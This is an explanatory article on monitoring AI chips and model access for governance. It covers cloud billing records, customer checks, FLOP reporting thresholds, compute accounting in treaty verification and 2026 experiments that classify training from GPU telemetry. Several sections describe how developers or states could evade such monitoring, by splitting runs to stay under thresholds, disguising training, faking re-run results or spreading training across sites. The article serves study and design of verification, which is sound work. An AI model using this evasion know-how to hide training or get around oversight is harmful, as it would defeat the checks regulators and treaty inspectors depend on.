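# Monitoring AI compute and model access: what detection can establish without enforcement

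## What is monitored, and how detection differs from enforcement

Monitoring AI compute and model access means gathering information about who uses AI hardware, who uses the finished systems, and for what purpose. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Model access is the use of a finished model through an account, without possessing the model itself. Cloud companies already keep detailed records of how their customers use chips, mainly for billing and maintenance, and AI developers can see the requests that arrive through their customers' accounts. One question for governance is whether such records could reveal that somebody is training a very powerful model without telling the authorities.

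Detecting a violation and stopping it are separate tasks, often done by different bodies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean detecting parties that break a rule, "after which one still needs to penalize or stop them". The paper compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council.

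### Chips, clusters and the companies that rent them

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to questions. Both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total FLOP measures the size of a training run. A 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold, the amount of compute above which a company must report information to an authority. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to perform that many.

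Developers therefore link chips into clusters. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues describe the clusters of early 2024 as tens of thousands of chips joined by fast networks. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's whole fleet of chips grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

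Not all AI compute goes into training. One copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, but a service with millions of users needs thousands. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. In 2024 research and training took more than half, and most of that went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A large, busy cluster at a leading AI company could therefore be serving users, running experiments or training a model for release.

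Knowing who owns AI compute does not reliably show who uses it. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from compute providers, companies that rent out AI chips, usually as a cloud service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Google shares its fleet among Google DeepMind, other internal work and outside customers. Nobody outside Google knows the proportions well, so the estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts other chips to H100s by their peak speed. Epoch AI also judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A list of the owners of big clusters would therefore miss some of the most important users and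 include many companies that do no frontier development.

### Accounts and finished models

Most AI users reach a model through an account, without renting chips. They send requests through an app or a programming interface, which lets one program call on another. The model's parameters stay on machines that the developer or its partners run.

Compute providers and model developers therefore see different things. A compute provider can see how heavily its chips are used and by whom, but ordinarily not the code or data on them. A model's developer can see what an account requests and what the model returns, but not what the customer does with the answers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction by excluding services that sell access to ready-made models from its definition of a compute provider. Sometimes another company is also involved.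 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run inside other firms' products, on compute that the developer may not control.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, links the two kinds of monitoring. Developers distill their own models to make them cheaper to run. An outsider with an account can also do it, with or without the owner's permission, and copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its parameters. The developer would see only a large volume of requests, while the training might take place on chips belonging to a provider that doesn't know where the data came from.

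Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which compute providers would borrow from banking, verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Providers already hold names, payment details, internet addresses and times of access, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. They suggest that anyone seeking a frontier-scale cluster should face the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients. This can include commissioning intelligence reports on the company's ultimate owners.

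### Why compute attracts monitors

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual technical case for watching compute: it is necessary, detectable, excludable and quantifiable. (The brief adds a fifth point, that the industry is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced chips. That mostly makes the other properties easier to exploit, since there are fewer parties to deal with.)

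Compute is necessary because general-purpose models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it. According to the figures Sastry and colleagues use, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 onwards. The link between compute and capability is weakest for narrow models, some of which are capable, and perhaps dangerous, on modest hardware. Adjusting an existing model also takes far less compute than training a new one.

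AI compute is detectable because large clusters need big buildings, cooling plant, construction permits and a great deal of electricity. Training spread across many small sites would be harder to find. Compute is also quantifiable, unlike the talent of a research team, because anyone with access can count the chips and multiply by their speed.

Detectability and quantifiability help people see what is happening, whereas excludability lets whoever holds the hardware stop it. The holder of a chip can cut a user off from it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, nobody can recall an algorithm once it is published, or a model's parameters once copies are circulating. A ministry that learns of a suspicious cluster in a private data centre has gained information, but the company still controls whether the cluster runs.

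### From a signal to a consequence

Six steps lead from a signal to a consequence: measuring the signal, drawing a conclusion about the activity, attributing it to someone, reporting it, deciding what to do, and intervening. A hypothetical case shows how much can be missing at each step.

Suppose a cloud company notices an unusual rental. A first-time customer, registered four months ago, has rented 10,000 chips for 60 days. Suppose also that the country's law requires developers to notify a regulator before any single training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

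*Measurement* comes cheaply. The billing system records chips and hours, and Heim and colleagues consider such records very hard for a customer to alter. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the most the customer could have done is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 60 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Real workloads fall well short of a chip's theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, the figure is about 2.1 × 10²⁵, still twice the threshold. The provider also has telemetry, which consists of routine hardware measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use, but it cannot see the code or the data.

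A monitor that owns the meters can trust their readings, but trust is harder when the suspect owns the data centre. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the collection software, which the operator controls, as the main weakness of on-chip readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that current chips expose little telemetry an outsider could trust.

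The next step is to *infer the activity*, which is known as workload classification. Heim and colleagues expect frontier-scale training to keep chips running at a steady rate for weeks, with regular traffic between them and almost none going out to the internet. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that many proposals for regulating AI implicitly assume that workloads can be classified reliably. Two numbers describe a detector's reliability. Recall is the share of real cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Heim and colleagues caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high for a provider in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

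Even if the work is training, the provider still does not know whether it is one run or several. Five successive runs of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce the same total, and none would come near the threshold. Compute accounting, which checks declared uses of a cluster against what the cluster could have done, sets an upper bound on the size of any single run but cannot by itself identify individual runs.

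*Attribution* means establishing who is responsible. The provider has a company name and a cleared payment, but it does not know whether the company acts for itself, for an undisclosed parent or for a foreign government. Under an international agreement, attribution also includes establishing whether the provider is complicit. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help with this, because a provider or host government can reasonably be expected to spot a violation on its own premises before an outsider does, so failing to report it would count against them.

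The steps so far all happen inside one company. A *report* passes the information to an authority, but without a legal duty to report, the provider may never make one. Providers have a commercial reason to keep their customers' affairs private. There is also a public reason for privacy, since hardware monitoring built to watch the largest models could also be used to surveil people with legitimate uses for their chips, as Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. Heim and colleagues propose that in many cases providers keep records and release them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant, with automatic reporting for cases such as large training runs.

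A regulator that does receive the report still has to interpret it. Unlike the provider, it can check whether the customer filed a notice. If there is none, the customer may have broken the law, or may have done five small runs. For ambiguous findings like this, Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. All of these responses require someone with the authority to demand them.

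*Intervention* is then technically easy while the rental lasts. The provider can close the account, reduce the number of chips or halt the job. It cannot at present block one model and leave the customer's other work alone, because singling out a model would require looking at code or data. Heim and colleagues want verification and enforcement kept distinct even when the same company does both, because an order to cut off a customer may rest on police intelligence rather than the provider's measurements, and a breach the provider finds may lead to a fine without any loss of access. If the 60 days are over, the customer has probably copied the trained parameters elsewhere, and closing the account will not recover them.

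The same reasoning applies to arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written for the research organisation RAND, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if he fears that the unfavourable consequences will outweigh his gains. In 1961 he asked, "after detection—what?", which Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls the fundamental question of compliance in arms control. The invented customer stands to gain a trained model, so good telemetry will not change its plans if the worst it can expect is a letter asking for clarification.

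### Four claims a monitor might support

Monitoring can be meant to establish at least four different things, and evidence that it can establish one may be only weak evidence that it can establish another. People often say that monitoring "works" or "fails" without saying which one they mean.

It is usually easiest to show that a *facility exists*, using satellite images, permits and power supply, although an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. It is much harder to tell from outside *what kind of work* goes on there. Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" between locating a data centre and determining its use, and most data centres also host non-AI work. Establishing *who is behind it* requires different evidence, such as identity documents, company registers or staff testimony. These facts need not be established in this order. A provider may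 know exactly who its customer is but not what the customer is computing, and a whistleblower may describe the work in detail before anybody has found the building.

Measurement alone, however precise, cannot establish that somebody broke a rule. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is lawful in a country with no threshold. In the country of the example, it is lawful only with a notice, but the chips draw the same power with or without one. To call the run a violation, an authority needs a rule that covers this actor and this activity, and facts that no sensor records, such as whether a form reached the right office or an exemption applied.

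The rule must also be one that evidence can test. A government may want to prevent harmful capabilities, but a power meter can't measure harmfulness, so the law has to name a measurable proxy, such as a quantity of FLOP or a score on a test. Reuel and colleagues treat this translation of aims into technical requirements as a separate capacity from assessing a system or verifying claims about it. The translation can go wrong independently of the other two. For example, a verifier might prove that a model stayed under a limit that was set in the wrong place.

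Lawmakers can make breaches easier to prove by choosing what to prohibit. Baker and colleagues observe that a party under suspicion may refuse to cooperate, and that an agreement can define this refusal as a procedural violation. In the invented case, if the customer had a duty to answer the regulator's questions within two weeks, the regulator could prove a breach by showing that the customer missed the deadline, without having to prove that it did one large run and not five small ones.

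## Design and modelling studies: what monitoring could reveal in principle

Much of the published work on monitoring AI compute consists of design studies, in which researchers use what they know about chips, data centres and cloud businesses to work out what a monitor could learn. A design study can establish that evidence would exist and be relevant to a rule, but finding out how often a detector would be right takes experiments.

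The studies also assume different adversaries. Heim and colleagues consider a cloud company checking its customers under domestic law. Baker and colleagues consider a state checking a rival state, where the developer, the cloud company and the chip supplier may all be working together to deceive the inspector. A method that works well for a cloud company may therefore be nearly useless to a treaty inspector.

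### What a provider can infer from its own records

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers about the data they collect. Besides customer and billing records, providers keep cluster-wide measurements such as power draw and traffic between machines. Some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are.

A provider can start to infer a job's type from the order itself. By 2024 standards, a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on a high-bandwidth network was much more likely than other customers to want them for large-scale training. The network layout adds information that the bill lacks, because machines that cannot communicate with each other cannot be working on the same run. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time then shows whether a run above a given size was possible. These coarse checks rule out nearly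 all customers.

For the few that remain, Heim and colleagues outline a procedure. The provider lists the hardware set-ups that could train a frontier model efficiently. It gathers measurements from known jobs on each set-up and uses them to set simple limits by hand or to train a classifier. When a customer rents one of those set-ups, the provider asks what it is for, compares the answer with the measurements, and investigates further if the classifier is unsure. The procedure is meant to distinguish the stages of a model's life: early design experiments, training on a large dataset, refinement of the trained model, and deployment.

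Refinement has since become harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model produces answers and its developers adjust its parameters according to how good the answers were, so a cluster doing this work alternates between inference and training. Heim and colleagues expected the signatures of training to change with algorithms and hardware, and concluded that providers would have to keep updating their classifiers.

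A provider can estimate a job's size in two ways. The "theoretical" estimate needs only billing data and an assumed utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that real work achieves. The "empirical" estimate uses readings from the machines, such as memory traffic, traffic between chips, power, and the instruction counts that many chips record with built-in counters. Power is a rough guide because it does not rise linearly with performance and a provider has to calibrate it for each device. Even good readings give only an upper bound on a single job's size.

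Power and traffic readings do not reveal which model the customer trained, on what data, or whether anybody tested it. For example, the 2023 US executive order had a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a provider could not tell from these readings whether the rule applied.

The scheme also assumes that the record-keeper is independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues point out that when the two are the same firm, or close financial partners, both gain from rapid progress and so have a reason to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower programmes and direct inspection for these cases, which include some of the largest AI developers.

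### The arithmetic of a 10²⁶ FLOP run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips, and that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is 40% of a peak speed of about 10¹⁵. On 10,000 chips the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days.

The total is about 69 million chip-hours, however the developer divides it between chips and days. The power figures below exclude cooling and assume 1.25 kilowatts per chip, based on Sastry and colleagues' calculation of more than 25 megawatts for 20,000 chips.

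| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5,300 | 18 months | 7 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 13 MW |
| 29,000 | 100 days | 36 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 125 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 1,250 MW |

A provider could notice heavy use before a customer reaches the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review by Ansari, describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set off a warning at chosen fractions of a threshold. The 10,000-chip customer would pass the halfway mark after about 145 days, leaving another 145 in which somebody could ask questions. A customer with a million chips would reach the threshold about a day and a half after the same warning.

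The number of chips a run needs depends heavily on the assumed speed of each chip. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies 2.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, about half the rate in the table. At the table's rate, about 32,000 chips would finish the run in 90 days. Someone who knows exactly how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, may therefore still misjudge the size of the run by a factor of two, unless the provider also measures utilisation.

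An authority that receives reports only of clusters above a hardware threshold can miss training runs large enough to reach a training threshold. The 2023 order, revoked in January 2025, also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, if their networking was fast enough. A cluster of 10,000 H100s falls far below that hardware threshold, but it can complete a run that reaches the training threshold in under ten months.

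### Declared and undeclared uses

Suspicion of one unusual rental is a weak basis for a treaty, because a state wants assurance about everything its rival is doing. Baker and colleagues therefore start by having organisations confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would check that these declarations are true and complete. The scheme covers work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months, and exempts smaller users.

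Checking the declarations breaks down into four subgoals:

- *Accuracy.* The declared work is what the chips really did.
- *Compliance.* The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules demand.
- *No hidden work in known clusters.* The declared jobs account for nearly all the computing that the declared clusters did.
- *No hidden clusters.* Nobody has a large undeclared stock of chips.

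If all four subgoals are met, every large-scale use of compute complies with the rules. The list also helps find what a proposal has missed. A violator will choose the easiest way through, so a scheme's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest subgoal. An inspectorate with a 90% chance of detecting a violation under each of three subgoals, and a 30% chance under the fourth, has about a 30% chance overall. Better power meters would not raise that overall chance if the weak point were detecting hidden clusters.

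Accuracy is the subgoal where the checking procedure is easiest to picture. An inspector picks random segments of a declared training run, re-runs them on trusted chips, and sees whether the results roughly match. If 5% of the segments were false and the test always recognised a false one, 60 random checks would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The second condition is the difficult one to meet. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might produce plausible results for work it never did, and they list better tests for this among the unsolved research problems. Re-running the work also requires a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides can secure, so that the inspector trusts the result and the developer knows nobody will steal its model.

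Checking compliance again requires choosing what to measure. Inspectors could run safety tests on a declared model without learning anything else about it, but the results would be only as reliable as the tests.

### Six layers, mostly unbuilt

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals. Their study, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, draws on the literature and 18 interviews with experts.

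| Layer | What it could show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data produced a given model or output | Current features are probably breakable, and flawed chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| External sensors, with re-running of samples | Whether declared jobs explain the power and chip-hours used | Wide margins of error, and possibly millions of sensors |
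| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation or false declaration that staff know about | Depends on how many accomplices there are, and how loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between what people say and what the operator declared | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Much the same, without the suspect's cooperation | Hard for third parties to check |

Security features inside the chip would reveal the most, because monitoring at every other layer means inferring from outside what the chip did. The basic technology exists. "Secure boot" lets a chip run only approved system software, and "Confidential Computing" lets several parties use a program on shared data without seeing each other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software.

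But skilled people keep breaking such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies, and an inspector would face a state whose engineers physically possess the chips. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

External devices avoid part of this problem, because inspectors can attach them to existing chips and choose suppliers they trust. They would still be a large undertaking, because small margins of error might require one sensor per chip, and the best network taps would have to sit on connections that manufacturers now build into the same package as the chip.

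The layers of monitoring that depend on people could start soonest. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. The published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and they leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. But a determined state could confine a violation to a small, closely watched team, and automation may reduce the number of people a project needs. Nobody has a good estimate of how often these methods would work.

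Two monitoring methods that each have a 50% chance of catching the same violation have a 75% chance together if they fail independently. Baker and colleagues call their layers of monitoring "largely independent" and argue that they even strengthen each other, because tampering with a sensor takes people who might report it. That is plausible, but the systems they describe mostly don't exist. They expect that violators could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they call for pilot programmes and tests by expert attackers.

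Ansari reaches a similar view from an engineering standpoint. He rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". He rates providers' billing records and coarse power monitoring as currently deployable. Customer checks are near-term because individual providers can do them easily but do not coordinate with each other. Workload classification is currently deployable where customers cooperate, but only near-term where they resist. A meter inside the chip that counts operations requires R&D.

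The methods that a treaty most needs are also the least mature. The on-chip meter, for example, is a sound idea but far from use. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks over a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so size is no obstacle. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but manufacturers built these for debugging and software can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years before enough chips carry them.

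### How compute accounting would find a gap

Compute accounting is the main way to check for hidden work in known clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe its aim as showing that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose an inspector reviews 90 days of activity on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Electricity meters show that the chips were active for 200 million of a possible 216 million chip-hours. The operator declares several training runs totalling 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspector can check that total from the declared models and datasets, because training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

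The inspector then converts the declared operations into chip-hours. At 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵, one chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the declared runs should have taken

1.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ = 125 million chip-hours.

That leaves 75 million chip-hours unexplained, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million. The gap is big enough to contain one.

The unexplained chip-hours could also have an innocent explanation. If the operator's engineers had managed only 25% of peak speed, the declared runs would account for all 200 million chip-hours. A cautious inspector assumes high efficiency, which makes the problem worse. At 50%, a level that Baker and colleagues say developers commonly reach in training, the unexplained part grows to 100 million. They suggest assuming an efficiency that the operator could achieve in practice, and giving the operator technical help to achieve it.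 That help would transfer technology, possibly to a rival.

A different method starts from electricity. If P(t) is the chips' power draw in watts and e(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy, then

total operations = ∫ P(t) · e(t) dt.

P is fairly easy to measure, but e is harder to estimate because it depends on the kind of arithmetic, memory traffic, temperature and wear on the chip. During training, chips also often repeat calculations to avoid storing intermediate results. The meter registers these repeats, but the declared total doesn't include them. Baker and colleagues would therefore cap the ratio of operations performed to operations declared.

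The last method they describe compares physical patterns. A declared job should produce a characteristic trace of power and traffic over time, and the inspector counts the chip-hours that match it. This avoids guessing at efficiency, but nobody has established how hard the traces are to fake.

All these methods get harder as clusters grow. A 10²⁶ FLOP run is 8% of what 100,000 H100s can do in a year, and 0.8% of what a million can do. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for Google DeepMind alone at the end of 2025 was about a million H100-equivalents. Meta's training throughput for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, apparently because of the temperature. Accounting that can find a hidden frontier run in a large company's fleet may therefore still miss a run that only just reaches a legal threshold.

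Scher and Thiergart prefer, where possible, to limit what the hardware can do. They propose groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still send text to users but could not exchange the much larger volumes of data that ordinary large-scale training requires. An inspector would then check cables rather than interpret signals. They consider this one of the more promising options, although it requires physical access and would become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

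### Divided runs and reporting thresholds

A threshold applies to a single training run, and a developer who wants to avoid it has an incentive to make a large run look like several small jobs, or like something else. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank transactions to stay under a reporting limit. Their conclusion is in the title. They propose detection algorithms and reason through a range of scenarios, and their conclusion depends on five assumptions:

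- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Those providers can record the key measurements for every job while preserving privacy.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- Customers want to finish within about 18 months.

The time limit makes the argument practical. Seferis and Fist accept that nobody can prevent a patient developer from ever training a large model. They want to make evasion so slow that the model is out of date when it arrives, and they count a delay to three years or more as success. By the arithmetic above, finishing 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 months takes about 5,300 H100s running continuously, while 2,600 would need three years. A monitor has to be able to connect the activities of customers at roughly that scale, which is much smaller than the clusters that make the news.

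Heim and colleagues give another reason why the largest runs would be hardest to conceal. Each new generation of frontier models has tended to need about ten times the training compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above existing models, a developer would have to spread a next-generation run over more than ten providers to keep every part below it, and barely that many suitable providers exist. The argument is much weaker for a run that is only slightly over the threshold.

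Information sharing is the weakest of the five assumptions because it depends more on politics than on technology. No provider can see whether its customers also use other providers. Seferis and Fist say that such reporting exists only in part, and that the US, the EU and China would have to coordinate. They hope that providers might exchange data voluntarily in the meantime, but Heim and colleagues note that this could raise antitrust problems and expose commercial secrets.

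The assumption about records holds when a cloud company has nothing to gain from its customer's deception. It can fail when a developer owns its data centres and so reports on itself, or when a state runs a secret project and tells its cloud companies what to report. Scher and Thiergart, who focus on the state project, conclude that classifying workloads from power readings and similar measures would probably be difficult. They also argue that an agreement banning large runs would push violators to spread training over many sites, so inspectors might have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. Seferis and Fist observe that the multi-site training experiments they reviewed, from 2023 and 2024, involved models of at most about a billion parameters, and that nobody knew whether the methods would work at the frontier. That was reassuring at the time, but it reflected the state of research,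 and in 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote of the "growing success" of such training.

The two positions are compatible. Within one country, finding divided runs looks achievable if providers are honest and have a duty to pool their records. Without that duty it probably isn't, however good each provider's own detector may be, and Ansari notes that classification also becomes less accurate when training is distributed across providers. Ansari also draws on a game-theoretic analysis by RAND to point out that customer checks do not depend on a compute threshold, because they use information about identity and intent. A regulator can therefore learn something useful from these checks about a customer whose jobs all fall below the threshold.

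### Whether FLOP still tracks capability

The discussion so far has assumed that the size of a training run is worth knowing. Its value depends on using FLOP as a proxy for a model's capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may have to address inference and the later refinement of models.

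Distillation weakens the first approximation. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens that a much larger model wrote. Its own training run takes

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is less than a hundredth of 10²⁶. Part of the ability of the larger model has passed into a run that no such threshold would notice. A rule could count the cost of producing the text as well, but a different company may hold those records.

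Heavier use of inference causes another mismatch, because a model that reasons at length before answering can outperform the same model answering at once, with the same training compute. Heim and colleagues treat inference compute as a measure of how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. It can therefore indicate the reach of a system already considered dangerous, but it can't identify which system is dangerous, and a small deployment of a very capable model would hardly register. Baker and colleagues concede that their scheme mostly leaves out such deployments, and that frontier models may not need to run at scale to do harm.

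The largest difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The rate is disputed, and a threshold's usefulness depends heavily on it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, or a month on 10,000 H100s. If it fell by a factor of ten each year, matching that model in two years would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or three days on the same chips. A regulator could keep a threshold roughly meaningful at the slower rate by revising it every couple of years, but at the faster rate the threshold would be obsolete before the legislature finished amending it.

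Growth in spending has the opposite effect. If the compute behind leading models doubles every six months, a fixed threshold that matches the frontier today will be one-sixteenth of the frontier in two years, and it will cover many developers who are far behind. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP for reasons like this. But no single threshold can correct for both trends, because raising it to spare ordinary developers also exempts models that efficiency gains have made more capable than their FLOP suggests.

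FLOP still has some use as an indicator. Baker and colleagues maintain that frontier development still takes thousands of specialised chips, even after reasoning models and DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that many people took as proof that small budgets were enough. New capabilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models, so an authority can start by monitoring the biggest runs. Heim and colleagues would add other indicators, such as the type of training data, the model's design and how autonomously it acts once deployed. A compute provider can't observe most of these without the customer's help.

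Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can prevent access to a fixed level of AI capability indefinitely. In their view, verification should focus on the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments that needed more time could restrict the manufacture and purchase of chips, at considerable cost.

That makes it important how soon better monitoring can be developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take at least five and a half years to become widespread. If efficiency improved threefold a year over that period, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would need about 2.4 × 10²³ at the end, which a hundred H100s could perform in ten weeks.

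## Laboratory experiments: can hardware readings identify AI training?

Compute accounting would be much easier if an inspector could tell which chip-hours went into training. In 2026 several research groups tested whether this is possible by running known jobs on real chips and using a classifier to infer the type of job from hardware readings alone. The classifiers were right about 97 or 98% of the time overall, but detection rates for training that the researchers had deliberately disguised ranged from 100% to less than 50%. Most of these results also assume that the readings are genuine.

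### Why training leaves a physical trace

A language model processes each token with a *forward pass*, in which data goes through the model's layers to produce an output. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Inference consists entirely of forward passes. Training adds a *backward pass*, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the model's error. At each layer, this takes two calculations the size of the forward one, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the layer before it. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter, bringing training to the six used in the accounting example. This is three times as many as inference on the same text. An *optimiser update* then changes the parameters.

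Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari carried out the broadest of the experiments, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They argue that a developer training a model can spread the energy use over a longer period, or train less, but cannot avoid the extra computation of the backward pass, which calculates how to change the model.

However, a power meter does not record how much text a chip has processed, and inference on three times as much text takes the same total arithmetic as training. Rahman and Tajdari demonstrate a version of this problem. They set up 286 non-training jobs on an H100 and worked out the "arithmetic intensity" of each, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. For 101 of them, or 35%, the figure fell within the range for training. A monitor that relied on this measure alone would mistake a lot of inference for training.

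The pattern over time is more distinctive. Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update. The update reads and rewrites parameters but does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this dip was the most useful feature for recognising training.

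### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used only readings that Nvidia chips already provide through the company's standard management software. The nine readings are how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Collecting them once a second does not measurably slow the job, and none exposes the model's parameters or data.

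The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs took about 117 chip-hours, an average of five minutes each. They consisted of

- 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised as something else;
- 352 inference runs, mostly of language models;
- 185 other runs, including scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

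From each stretch of readings, Rahman and Tajdari calculated 166 quantities, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell regularly. They then classified the readings with a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the quantities, and the forest combines the trees' results. The random forest did slightly better than the other methods they tried. A simple linear model reached only 90% accuracy, which suggests that combinations of readings matter more than any single one.

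Across all nine chip models, the forest separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Its recall was 98.9% and its false-positive rate 3.06%.

These rates apply to short stretches of time rather than whole jobs. The classifier judges 30-second windows of readings, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. According to a footnote in the paper, the headline result is based on 26,496 windows from 1,396 runs. So 3.06% is the share of non-training windows that the classifier wrongly labelled as training. A day-long job produces 5,760 windows, and a monitor would need a rule for combining their results before accusing anyone. Rahman and Tajdari do not test such a rule, so the error rate per job is unknown.

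The same footnote makes it unclear whether the 98.2% excludes disguised runs. Rahman and Tajdari present it as a baseline without disguises, but 1,396 runs is nearly the whole collection, which includes the 421 disguised ones. Their average accuracy of 97.6% from another test is a better guide to how the classifier would handle an ordinary program it had not seen before. In that test, they left one undisguised program at a time out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on it.

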